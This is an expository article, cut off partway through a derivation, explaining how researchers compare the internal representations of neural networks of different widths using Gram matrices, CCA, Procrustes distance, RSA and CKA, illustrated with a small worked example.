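# Comparing neural networks of different widths through similarity structure on shared inputs

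## What is being compared when two networks are compared?

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before it and uses its weights to compute a new list. The last list is the output, such as a score for each possible label or a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts the weights to fit a body of data. Two networks can differ in their design, initial random weights and training data and still do the same job about equally well.

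To find out whether two networks do the same task in the same way, researchers compare the lists of numbers produced by their intermediate layers. They run both networks on the same inputs, record the output of one layer from each, and measure how closely the records agree. The main complication is that the layers usually differ in size. One network may describe a photograph with 768 numbers and another with 4,096.

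### Why researchers compare networks

Much of the demand for comparing networks comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of networks in order to explain and control what they do. The work is slow, and researchers mostly study one model at a time. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the great majority of this work has covered three families of model, and how far the findings generalise beyond them remains open. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes this as a sampling problem. A researcher who studies one language model has a sample from a population of models, and nobody has settled what a representative sample would look like.

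A finding can also hold across networks in one respect but not in another. Trott studied attention heads, the components of a language model that control how much each token (a word or piece of a word) draws on the others. He looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of the open Pythia models, each trained nine times from different random starting weights. These heads appeared at about the same point in training in all of them, after about 1,000 steps or 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more. *What, Where, and How* (2026), which compares models that process computer code, reports a similar case. The layers that carry the structure of the code come early in DeepSeek and late in Qwen, so their location is specific to each model.

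In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak and a strong version of the idea that networks end up alike. Under weak universality, models arrive at the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation but may encode them differently. Under strong universality, the internal encodings themselves approach a common form, so detailed findings from one model would transfer more readily to another. Barez and colleagues consider the strong version less well supported. Its evidence comes mostly from the kind of similarity scores described here, and they call recent results of that kind fragile.

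Other researchers study convergence for its own sake. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data, are approaching one shared statistical model of the world. If this is right, a network trained only on images and one trained only on text should increasingly represent the same things as similar.

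### Layers, widths and tables of activations

A layer's activations are the numbers it computes, one from each of its units, and its width is the number of units. A layer of width *d* therefore produces a vector of length *d* for each input. The representation is the function that maps every possible input to the vector of activations at one chosen layer. Huh and colleagues use the word in this sense. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the table that results from running the function on a particular list of inputs. It helps to have a separate name for the table, since the function is also defined on inputs outside that list.

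A layer's activation matrix records its responses to a set of inputs. For *n* inputs and a layer of width *d*, the matrix has *n* rows and *d* columns. Row *i* holds the layer's response to input *i*, and column *j* holds unit *j*'s responses to all the inputs. In image-processing networks, a layer's activations often form a grid, which researchers flatten into a single vector to make each row.

Many methods begin by centring the activation matrix, which means subtracting from each column its mean over the *n* inputs. This gives each unit an average activation of zero and removes any constant offset that a layer adds to all its responses.

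Comparing two rows of a network's matrix shows how similar the corresponding inputs are *within that one network*. A common choice is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For vectors of fixed length, it is large when they point in the same direction and zero when they are at right angles. Doing this for every pair of inputs gives an *n*-by-*n* similarity matrix, called a Gram matrix when the similarities are inner products. Another common choice is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, where a smaller value means the inputs are more similar.

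### The inputs used for the comparison

Each entry in these tables comes from a particular input that researchers chose. An input distribution assigns a probability to each possible input. For example, it might produce photographs of kitchens, beaches and streets in certain proportions. Researchers can't run a network on every input a distribution might produce, so they draw a finite sample of *n* inputs, and the activation matrix records the representation at only those *n* inputs. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) defines the matrix relative to a fixed set of inputs, so a different set yields a different matrix.

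A score computed from the sample is thus an estimate of the score for the whole distribution, and it can be systematically too high or too low. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) traces part of this error to pairs that compare an input with itself. An input always resembles itself, so these pairs raise many common scores. They lie on the diagonal of the similarity matrix, which holds a quarter of the entries when there are four inputs and a thousandth when there are a thousand. The same problem arises when researchers can observe only some of the units. This matters most in neuroscience. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that recordings capture a fraction of the neurons and that adding more stimuli does not make up for the missing ones.

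A large sample may still come from the wrong distribution. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) gives the example of a stimulus set with too many items from some categories and too few from others. Drawing more inputs in the same way does not correct the error. The remedy in this case is to weight each input by how much more or less often it should have appeared, which requires knowing the intended proportions.

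The input distribution of a comparison also need not be related to the training distribution, the source of the data from which a network learned. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data, running them all on images from one collection, Places-365. To compare vision models with language models, they used captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the image to the vision model and the caption to the language model. In that case, "the same input" means the same image-and-caption pair, and row *i* of both matrices refers to pair *i*.

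In *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) deliberately separate the training distribution from the distribution of inputs used for comparison. In one test, they add an artificial clue to the training data. The clue always indicates the correct label for some models, is random for others, and is correct in a fixed share of cases for the rest. They then run every model on the same test set, in which the clues are random. If they had run each model on its own training data, a difference between two similarity matrices could have come from the inputs instead of the networks. Using the same inputs rules out that explanation, but the result describes the networks only on those inputs, and their similarity may differ on others.

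### Similar representations and similar outputs

Comparing the outputs of two networks is simpler than comparing their intermediate layers. Klabunde and colleagues call similarity between outputs functional and similarity between intermediate layers representational. Outputs are easier to compare because their columns have fixed meanings. If two networks sort images into the same ten classes, column 3 is the score for the same class in both, so one can compare the numbers directly. In an activation matrix, column 3 holds the activations of the third unit, and the order of the units is arbitrary. Most representational measures therefore ignore column order, which makes them unsuitable for outputs. They would give a perfect similarity score to two networks that differed only in that one swapped the labels for cats and dogs.

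Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different hidden representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works this out exactly for a two-layer linear network. The first weight matrix *W*₁ turns the input *x* into the hidden vector *h* = *W*₁*x*, and the second turns *h* into the output *W*₂*h*. For any invertible square matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ by *QW*₁ and *W*₂ by *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because *Q* cancels in *W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x*. The hidden vector, however, becomes *Qh*. If *Q* only rotates or reflects, all inner products between hidden vectors stay the same. If it stretches some directions more than others, the similarity matrix generally changes even though the outputs do not.

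The nonlinear networks used in practice have the same kind of freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 of the training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every image in the training set. Another of their constructions widens the layer by adding hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The new activations don't affect later layers, so the network's outputs are unchanged, but the widened layer has a different similarity matrix.

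These constructions show that such networks exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. Braun and colleagues also prove that, in the linear case, the solutions most robust to random noise in the weights all share a single similarity matrix, fixed by the training data. Pressure towards such robustness could therefore make the similarity matrices of separately trained networks more alike. They regard this pressure as a bias that some training methods may have, and warn against assuming it without evidence.

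Conversely, whether similar representations imply similar outputs depends on what "similar" means. In Braun and colleagues' setting they need not, because two networks can share a hidden layer and differ in the weights that read it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task whose answer the input determines. Its definition of representational similarity is much stricter in one way, since the two representations must contain exactly the same information about the input. The guarantee also concerns the predictions that an ideal reader could extract from each layer, whatever the network's own later layers do with it, so the two results are compatible. Almudévar and Ortega's initial definition also leaves out geometry, which is what similarity matrices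 and nearest neighbours compare. The matrix *Q* above loses no information, so the hidden layers before and after it count as similar even when their similarity matrices differ.

### Four inputs and two networks

A small example shows what information is available for these comparisons. Network A has a layer of width 1, and network B has a layer of width 2. Both receive the same four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and respond as follows.

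| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | (0, 0) |
| *b* | 1 | (1, 0) |
| *c* | 3 | (1, 3) |
| *d* | 7 | (5, 3) |

A's activation matrix has four rows and one column, and B's has four rows and two columns. Matrix subtraction works entry by entry, so it requires matrices of the same shape, and 3 minus (1, 3) is undefined. Adding a column of zeros to A's matrix would make the shapes match, but nothing in either network indicates which of B's two units should be matched with A's only unit.

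Inner products and distances can be computed directly within each network. The inner product of *c* and *d* is 3 × 7 = 21 in A and 1 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 14 in B. Centring changes the inner products but not the distances, because it moves every point in a network by the same amount. The mean of A's column is 2.75, so *c* moves to 0.25 and *d* to 4.25. Their inner product drops to about 1.06, while the distance between them stays at 4. In B, *b* and *d* differ by 4 in one coordinate and 3 in the other, so the distance between them is 5. The distances for all pairs are given in two tables, one per network, rounded here to two decimals.

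| | A: *a* | A: *b* | A: *c* | A: *d* | B: *a* | B: *b* | B: *c* | B: *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3.16 | 5.83 |
| *b* | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| *c* | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3.16 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| *d* | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 5.83 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Both tables are 4 by 4 because there are four inputs, and they would still be 4 by 4 even if B had a thousand units. Each position refers to the same pair of inputs in both tables. The distance between *c* and *d* is 4 in both networks, but the distance between *b* and *d* is 6 in A and 5 in B.

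## Why do networks of different widths have no shared space?

A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Distances and angles are defined only within a single space, so these two vectors have no distance or angle between them. Multiplying the shorter vector by a matrix with 4,096 rows and 768 columns would convert it to 4,096 numbers, but there are infinitely many such matrices. Because each network learned its weights separately, neither contains any information about which matrix to use.

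### Equal width is not enough

Two layers of 768 units each produce vectors of the same length, so one can be subtracted from the other, but the result is not meaningful because it assumes that the units of both networks happen to be in corresponding orders. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that shuffling a layer's units, and the outgoing weights to match, produces an equivalent network. A layer of 768 units has 768! possible orders, a number with 1,885 digits.

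Many layers also allow rescaling. A common example is a layer that uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and its bias (the constant it adds) by 10 makes its activation ten times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change, so later layers receive the same numbers as before. Each unit can have its own factor, so the distances between inputs in this layer can change a great deal while the network's outputs stay the same.

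A ReLU layer does not in general allow rotations, which mix the units, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. Other parts of a network do allow them, such as attention heads. An attention head computes how much one token attends to another from the inner product of the first token's query vector and the second token's key vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that applying any invertible matrix to all the queries, and the inverse of its transpose to all the keys, leaves the inner products and therefore the network's function unchanged.

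The query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have an inner product of 5. If we multiply the first entry of every query by 10 and divide the first entry of every key by 10, these vectors become (10, 2) and (0.3, 1), and their inner product is still 5. But the relations among the keys change. The cosine between the keys (3, 1) and (1, 3), which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, rises from 0.6 to about 0.97.

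KeyDiff, a method for saving memory in language models, discards stored keys according to the cosines between them. Yao and colleagues note that two settings of the weights that compute the same function can lead such a method to discard different tokens. The rotary position encodings of many language models reduce the freedom to change queries and keys without changing the function, but don't remove it. This freedom also depends on where one reads the activations, since the same change to queries and keys doesn't affect the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

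### Three groups of transformations

To compare representations, researchers have to decide which of these changes to ignore as mere changes of description. An equivalence group is a set of transformations they ignore. It is a group in the mathematical sense because combining any two members, or undoing any one, gives another member. Yao and colleagues distinguish three equivalence groups, each contained in the one before. Here *h* is an activation vector, *M* is any invertible matrix, *R* is a rotation or reflection, *s* is a positive number and *t* is a fixed vector.

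| Group | Transformation | What it preserves | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | *h* → *Mh* + *t* | Straight lines, parallel lines, the dimension of subspaces | Angles, lengths, nearest neighbours |
| Similarity | *h* → *sRh* + *t* | Also angles and ratios of distances, and so nearest neighbours | Absolute distances |
| Isometry | *h* → *Rh* + *t* | Also absolute distances | Position and orientation |

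In the earlier example, network B's responses to *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 3) and (5, 3). Rotating all four points leaves the distance table unchanged. Doubling every coordinate doubles every distance, so *b*'s nearest neighbour is still *a*. Dividing only the second coordinate by 6, which is an affine change, moves *c* to (1, 0.5). The nearest neighbour of *b* is then *c*, at a distance of 0.5, because *a* is still at a distance of 1.

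A larger group of transformations leaves fewer properties unchanged, and researchers disagree about how large the group should be. One argument for the affine group is that, in Braun and colleagues' example, the next layer's weights undo any invertible matrix applied to the activations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, accept this but argue that it leaves out training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Stretching the inputs along some directions therefore changes what a network learns, while rotating them does not, at least when the random starting weights favour no direction. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different starting weights have similar directions of greatest variation. They conclude that a similarity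 measure should ignore rotations and overall scale but not arbitrary invertible maps.

Yao and colleagues start from the function a network computes. If a quantity changes when one rewrites the weights without changing the function, they regard it as a property of those particular weights. They allow that it may still be a real regularity of trained networks, but only if researchers show that it is stable across training runs. Kornblith and colleagues provide some evidence of such stability in the agreement they found between separately trained networks, although those networks were small image classifiers.

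None of the three groups solves the problem of different widths, because every transformation in them maps a space to itself and so cannot turn a vector of length 768 into one of length 4,096. The groups describe how much of each layer's geometry is arbitrary. Relating two layers of different widths requires a further construction, and researchers have several to choose from.

### Matching units one to one

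If two networks differed only in the order of their units, we could reorder one to match the other and compare them directly. Li and colleagues tested how close real networks come to meeting this condition. They trained four image classifiers of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, starting from different random weights. All four reached an accuracy of about 58.7%. For a pair of these networks, they correlated the activations of every unit with those of every unit in the same layer of the other network, then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

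Many units had a close counterpart, especially in the first convolutional layer, where only 17% had no match with a correlation above 0.5. In the next four layers, 37%, 63%, 92% and 75% of the units had no such match. Matching units by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, gave similar pairs.

Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may divide the same work among different numbers of units. If one network uses six units for faces and the other uses five, a one-to-one pairing matches the sixth unit with an unrelated one. So they also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of a few units in the other network. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units was enough for a fairly accurate prediction. From the third layer on, predictions were poor even with all the other network's units, and the researchers could not explain why.

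These networks had the same number of units in each layer. If one layer has 768 units and the other has 4,096, a one-to-one pairing leaves at least 3,328 units in the wider layer unpaired, however similar the networks are.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, match sets of units between networks. Their method uses each unit's column of the activation matrix, which has one entry for each of the *n* shared inputs. These columns have length *n* whatever the network's width, so units from different networks can be compared in the same space. This space does not allow the same comparison for the activation vectors of single inputs.

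In this method, two sets of units match if each unit's column is a weighted sum of the other set's columns, within a chosen margin of error. The sets can differ in size. The union of two matches is also a match, so there is a single largest match, and its share of all the units serves as a similarity score. Wang and colleagues applied this method to networks of the same design trained from different starting weights, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero for deep networks. Layers near the input scored higher, and layers near the output sometimes did too, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the networks having the same inputs and nearly the same outputs. Matches between single units or small sets were rare in all layers.

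Wang and colleagues do not determine whether the networks had learned different things or the test was unsuitable. In either case, individual units can't be expected to correspond, even between networks of the same design.

### Fitting a map from one layer to another

A looser approach models each unit of one network as a weighted sum of all the units of the other, plus a constant. Linear regression finds the weights that minimize the squared error. These weights form a rectangular matrix, so the two networks can have different widths.

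In the earlier example, network A responds to the four inputs with 0, 1, 3 and 7. If *x* and *y* are network B's two activations, then A's activation is exactly *x* + ⅔*y* for all four inputs. For *d*, this gives 5 + ⅔ × 3 = 7. B therefore predicts A perfectly. The best linear prediction of B from A accounts for only 84% of the variance in B's activations, because A has one unit and its predictions all lie on a line, but B's four points do not. The same asymmetry arises between layers of 768 and 4,096 units, since linear predictions from the narrower layer can span at most 768 of the wider layer's dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues classify linear regression as an asymmetric similarity index.

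The map also depends on the inputs used to fit it. Suppose that A responded to a fifth input with 10 and B with (0, 3). The formula predicts 2, so the perfect fit would be an accident of the first four inputs. Such accidents happen easily with large layers, because a prediction from 768 units has 769 adjustable numbers for each unit it predicts. With 769 inputs or fewer, it can usually reproduce any activations.

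Model stitching tests a map between two networks by running the first network up to a chosen layer, applying the map, and feeding the result into the remaining layers of the second. If the combined network still performs well, the second network can use what the first one computes. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched pairs of image classifiers that had the same design but different starting weights. They fitted the map in two ways, by minimising the squared error between the two sets of activations and by training the map so that the combined network reproduced the second network's outputs, with all other weights frozen.

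Training the maps on the outputs worked much better than fitting them to the activations alone. On ResNet-20, a standard small image classifier, the combined network came close to the second network's accuracy at most layers and reached 80% of it at the worst layer. Maps fitted to the activations alone did well at some layers and failed completely at others. A small squared error therefore doesn't guarantee that the second network can use the result, because some small errors strongly affect its later layers.

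Csiszárik and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-20s up to four times as wide as the standard version. The relative accuracy was already high at the standard width and rose further as the networks became wider. But they always joined two networks of equal width, so the result does not show how well a narrow network fits a wide one. The method could also join networks of different widths by using a rectangular map, but it is unclear what a success would mean.

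A stitching layer is trained, so it can itself contribute to the combined network's accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched networks trained on ImageNet into networks trained to recognise attributes of celebrities' faces. Depending on the layer, the combined networks kept between 97% and 99.8% of the original accuracy. Always giving the most common answer would have kept about 88%, so the margin is smaller than it looks, but the stitching layer still made features from one task usable for another. Good performance also does not identify one correct way to place the two connected layers in a common space. At the first three layers of one network design, they trained several stitching layers that all performed well, but the average of two such stitching layers often did not.

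### Canonical correlation and its limit

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats both networks alike. It finds a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second network's units whose values over the *n* inputs correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds more pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower network has no dimensions left. The score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. The two lists of weights can have lengths 768 and 4,096 because CCA correlates only the resulting sums, which have one value for each input.

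CCA ignores every affine change to either network, because adjusting the weights can always compensate for it. This is too permissive for some purposes. In the small example, A's activation is an exact weighted sum of B's, so the only canonical correlation is 1, and A and B get a perfect score even though their distance tables differ.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that every similarity index that ignores invertible linear maps fails when there are too few inputs. Let *X* and *Y* be activation matrices with *n* rows, one per input, and *p* columns, one per unit. Suppose both have rank *n*, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many units as inputs. Let *s*(*X*, *Z*) be the index's score for *X* and a third activation matrix *Z*. If *s*(*X*, *Z*) = *s*(*XM*, *Z*) for every invertible *M*, then *s*(*X*, *Z*) = *s*(*Y*, *Z*), so every rank-*n* representation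 of that width gets the same score against *Z*.

To prove this, it is enough to find an invertible matrix *M* that turns *X* into *Y*. *X* has *n* independent rows in a space of *p* dimensions, so we can add *p* − *n* rows to make an invertible square matrix *X*′. The same procedure turns *Y* into an invertible matrix *Y*′. Let *M* = *X*′⁻¹*Y*′. Then *X*′*M* = *Y*′, and the top *n* rows give *XM* = *Y*. Since multiplying by an invertible matrix does not change the index, *X* and *Y* have the same score.

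For example, suppose two networks with two units each receive the same two inputs. One represents them as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, and the other as (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), which almost coincide. An invertible matrix turns one pair into the other, so an index of this kind cannot distinguish a network that represents the inputs as unrelated from one that represents them as nearly the same.

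The theorem concerns two matrices of the same width, but it extends to different widths if the index is unchanged by an invertible map of either matrix. One can then apply the theorem to each matrix in turn. Suppose a network with 768 units and another with 4,096 are both run on 500 images. If both matrices have rank 500, the score is the same as for two matrices of random numbers with those shapes. For CCA, that score is 1. CCA centres the columns first, which lowers the highest possible rank to 499, but the same argument applies at that rank.

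More inputs remove this degeneracy, but an index that is invariant to invertible maps still gives a direction with hardly any variance the same weight as one that accounts for most of the layer's variance. Kornblith and colleagues tested indexes by asking whether they could match each layer of an image classifier to the same layer of a separately trained copy. CCA succeeded 1.4% of the time when they averaged the correlations and 10.6% when they averaged the squares, while CKA, which compares similarity matrices, succeeded 99.3% of the time. CCA did much better on Transformer networks that translated English into German, finding the right layer between 85% and 95% of the time.

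Researchers have tried to fix CCA by discarding low-variance directions before computing the correlations, a method called SVCCA. Because variance depends on scale, some invertible maps now change the result. SVCCA helped little in the image-classifier test, with success rates of 9.9% and 15.1%.

### Padding with zeros and rotating

The remaining construction allows only rotations and reflections. One pads the narrower matrix with columns of zeros until the shapes match, then finds the rotation or reflection that brings the two sets of points as close together as possible. This step is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) place it in a more general framework, which Yao and colleagues describe as choosing a group, treating all representations related by that group as the same, and obtaining a distance between the resulting classes.

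Let *X* and *Y* be the centred activation matrices, with *X* the narrower, and let *X*₀ be *X* with the extra columns of zeros. Let *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ be the two Gram matrices, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The zeros add nothing to any inner product, so *X*₀*X*₀ᵀ is also equal to *K*. The task is to choose the rotation or reflection *R* that minimises ‖*Y* − *X*₀*R*‖², the sum of the squared differences between all entries. Expanding the square gives

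‖*Y* − *X*₀*R*‖² = ‖*Y*‖² + ‖*X*₀*R*‖² − 2 tr(*Y*ᵀ*X*₀*R*),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The diagonal of a Gram matrix holds the squared lengths of the rows, so ‖*Y*‖² = tr *L*. Rotation does not change lengths, so ‖*X*₀*R*‖² = tr *K*. Only the last term depends on *R*, and the best *R* makes tr(*Y*ᵀ*X*₀*R*) as large as possible.

Kornblith and colleagues give the solution. The largest possible value is the sum of the singular values of *X*₀ᵀ*Y*, which are the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its principal directions. It remains to express this sum through *K* and *L*. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of *X*₀ᵀ*YY*ᵀ*X*₀, which is *X*₀ᵀ*LX*₀. Moving a factor from the front of a product to the back leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, so these are also the nonzero eigenvalues of *LX*₀*X*₀ᵀ = *LK*. Write √*K* for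 the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is *K*. By the same rule, *LK* = *L*√*K*√*K* has the same nonzero eigenvalues as √*K* *L* √*K*. The square root of this last matrix therefore has the singular values as its nonzero eigenvalues, and its trace is their sum. The minimum is

tr *K* + tr *L* − 2 tr √(√*K* *L* √*K*).

The formula no longer contains the widths, the padding or the rotation. For the networks A and B, tr *K* is 28.75 and tr *L* is 23.75. A has only one unit, so there is only one singular value, about 23.92. The minimum is 28.75 + 23.75 − 2 × 23.92, or about 4.65, so A and B differ when only rotations are allowed, even though CCA scored them as identical.

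The Procrustes distance is the square root of this minimum. Isometries don't affect it, but changes of scale do. For example, doubling A's activations would raise the minimum from 4.65 to about 43. To remove the effect of overall scale, researchers can first divide each centred matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The minimum is zero exactly when *K* = *L*, so two layers with the same Gram matrix differ only by padding and rotation, whatever their widths. Any index that ignores padding and rotation can therefore be computed from *K* and *L* alone. This includes CCA and the share of variance explained by linear regression. Matching individual units requires more than *K* and *L* because it depends on the original axes, as do stitching scores because they depend on the later layers.

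One can therefore build a shared space for a layer of 768 units and one of 4,096, but the networks do not determine it. Whoever builds it chooses which transformations to allow and which inputs to use to fix the map or rotation. The choice of transformations alone can move A and B from a perfect match to a measurable distance apart. The shared space is unnecessary for indexes that ignore rotation, because two *n*-by-*n* tables of inner products contain everything the comparison uses.

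## How does a similarity matrix replace the shared space?

Computing the Gram matrix *K* = *XX*ᵀ sums over the units, so the size of *K* depends only on the number of inputs. Layers of 768 and 4,096 units run on the same 1,000 inputs both produce a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. The rank of *K*, its number of linearly independent rows, still cannot exceed the layer's width *d*. Network A in the four-input example has one unit, so all the rows of its *K* are multiples of a single row.

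### What the matrix keeps

The Procrustes formula implies that *XX*ᵀ = *YY*ᵀ exactly when *Y* = *X*₀*R* for some rotation or reflection *R*. Here *X*₀ is *X* with columns of zeros added until it has *q* columns, as many as the wider matrix *Y*. A direct proof also shows how to build *R*.

If *Y* = *X*₀*R*, where *R* is a rotation or reflection, then *RR*ᵀ = *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, so *YY*ᵀ = *X*₀*RR*ᵀ*X*₀ᵀ = *X*₀*X*₀ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ.

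Conversely, suppose that both layers have the same matrix *K*. For any weights *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ, the weighted sums Σ*c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ of the rows of *X*₀ and Σ*c*ᵢ*y*ᵢ of the rows of *Y* have the same squared length, Σ*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ*K*ᵢⱼ, taken over all pairs. If two sets of weights give the same vector in *X*₀, their difference gives a vector of length zero there, and therefore also in *Y*. The map from Σ*c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ to Σ*c*ᵢ*y*ᵢ is thus well defined. It is linear and preserves lengths, so it rotates or reflects the space spanned by the rows of *X*₀ onto the space spanned by the rows of *Y*. Both spaces have dimension *r*, and each leaves *q* − *r* dimensions unused. Any rotation of one set of unused dimensions onto the other completes *R*.

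Once the activations are centred, the distances between inputs contain the same information as the Gram matrix, so a method can start from either. The squared distance between inputs *i* and *j* is *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ. For *c* and *d* in network A, this gives 0.0625 + 18.0625 − 2 × 1.0625 = 16, the square of their distance of 4. We can recover the centred Gram matrix from the table of squared distances by subtracting from each entry its row mean and column mean, adding the overall mean, and multiplying by −½.

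### From psychology to neural networks

The idea of comparing relations instead of the things related comes from psychology, where Roger Shepard called it second-order isomorphism. An observer's internal state on seeing a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a flash of green light. Thirty years after Shepard's proposal, Edelman (1998) built a theory of vision on it in *Representation is representation of similarities*. He concluded that a visual system should represent the similarities among shapes and need not reconstruct each shape.

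Edelman compared shapes in the world with an observer's internal states, while Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compared two neural networks. They published a fuller account in 2000. They were answering the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who objected to the view that closeness between activation vectors captures closeness in meaning. Fodor and Lepore argued that two networks' spaces could count as the same only if their dimensions had the same meanings, but whether meanings match across networks was the original question. Laakso and Cottrell replied that one need only check whether the activation vectors are the same distances apart in both networks. The dimensions need not have the same meanings, or even be equal in number.

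They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into five colours. Each sample was a set of light readings at 12 wavelengths. They encoded these readings in four ways and trained five networks, each with three hidden units, on each encoding. They then computed the distances between all pairs of samples in each network's hidden layer and correlated these distances across networks. The correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding. For three of the four encodings, they were also above 0.8 between networks with different encodings.

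Part of this agreement was already in the inputs, since the distances in two of these encodings had a correlation of almost 1. The fourth encoding is more informative because it replaced the readings with each sample's serial number, and its input distances were almost uncorrelated with the others. The hidden layers trained on it still correlated with the rest, though somewhat less strongly. However, the serial numbers followed the order of the colours, and all the networks had to produce the same five labels, which by itself pushes samples of one colour together. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units and again found similar representations.

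Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, brought the method to neuroscience and gave it its usual name, RSA. RSA tests a computer model against recordings of brain activity by comparing their tables of dissimilarities, so researchers don't have to decide which unit of the model corresponds to which neuron or voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan). Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe such a table as showing which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

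### The steps of RSA

The procedure for two networks is as follows.

1. Run both networks on the same *n* inputs and record one layer of each.
2. Within each network, compute the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs, for example the distance between their activation vectors.
3. List the entries below the diagonal of each table, in the same order for both networks. Each list has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries. The rest of the table repeats them or compares an input with itself.
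4. Correlate the two lists.

Klabunde and colleagues separate the choice of an inner function, which compares inputs within a network, from the choice of an outer function, which compares the resulting lists. For the outer function, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its rank from smallest to largest. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses it to relate brain scans, electrical recordings from the scalp and the layers of an image-processing network. With 24 object conditions, each list has 276 entries.

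A common inner function is one minus the correlation between two activation vectors. The correlation subtracts each vector's mean over the units, so rotating the layer can change it. It also needs more than a few units, because it is undefined in network A, which has one unit, and can only be 1, −1 or undefined in network B, which has two.

Straight-line distance has neither problem. For the pairs *a*–*b*, *a*–*c*, *a*–*d*, *b*–*c*, *b*–*d* and *c*–*d*, the distances are 1, 3, 7, 2, 6 and 4 in A and 1, 3.16, 5.83, 3, 5 and 4 in B. The pairs rank in the same order by distance in A and B, so the rank correlation is exactly 1. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the distances themselves, is about 0.97.

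Two different arrangements of points can have a perfect rank correlation, as A and B do even though A's four points lie on a line and B's do not. Edelman notes that the order of all the distances can be enough to recover the arrangement, except for its overall position and orientation. This takes many more than four points, because each new point adds comparisons that restrict where the others can be.

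### Two formulas for linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed comparing networks with CKA, centred kernel alignment. When the similarities are inner products, this is linear CKA, which equals the RV coefficient that statisticians have used since the 1970s. Let *X* and *Y* be centred, with Gram matrices *K* and *L*. Multiply each entry of *K* by the entry of *L* in the same position and add up the products. Because the matrices are symmetric, the sum is tr(*KL*). It is large when the two networks give high similarity to the same pairs, but it also grows with the overall size of the activations. Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices removes this effect:

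CKA = tr(*KL*) / √(tr(*K*²) tr(*L*²)).

This is the cosine of the angle between *K* and *L*, each treated as one long vector, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) also describes it. It runs from 0 to 1, rather than from -1 to 1, because its numerator is a sum of squares, as the other formula shows.

To obtain that formula, substitute *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ and move the last factor to the front, which does not change a trace:

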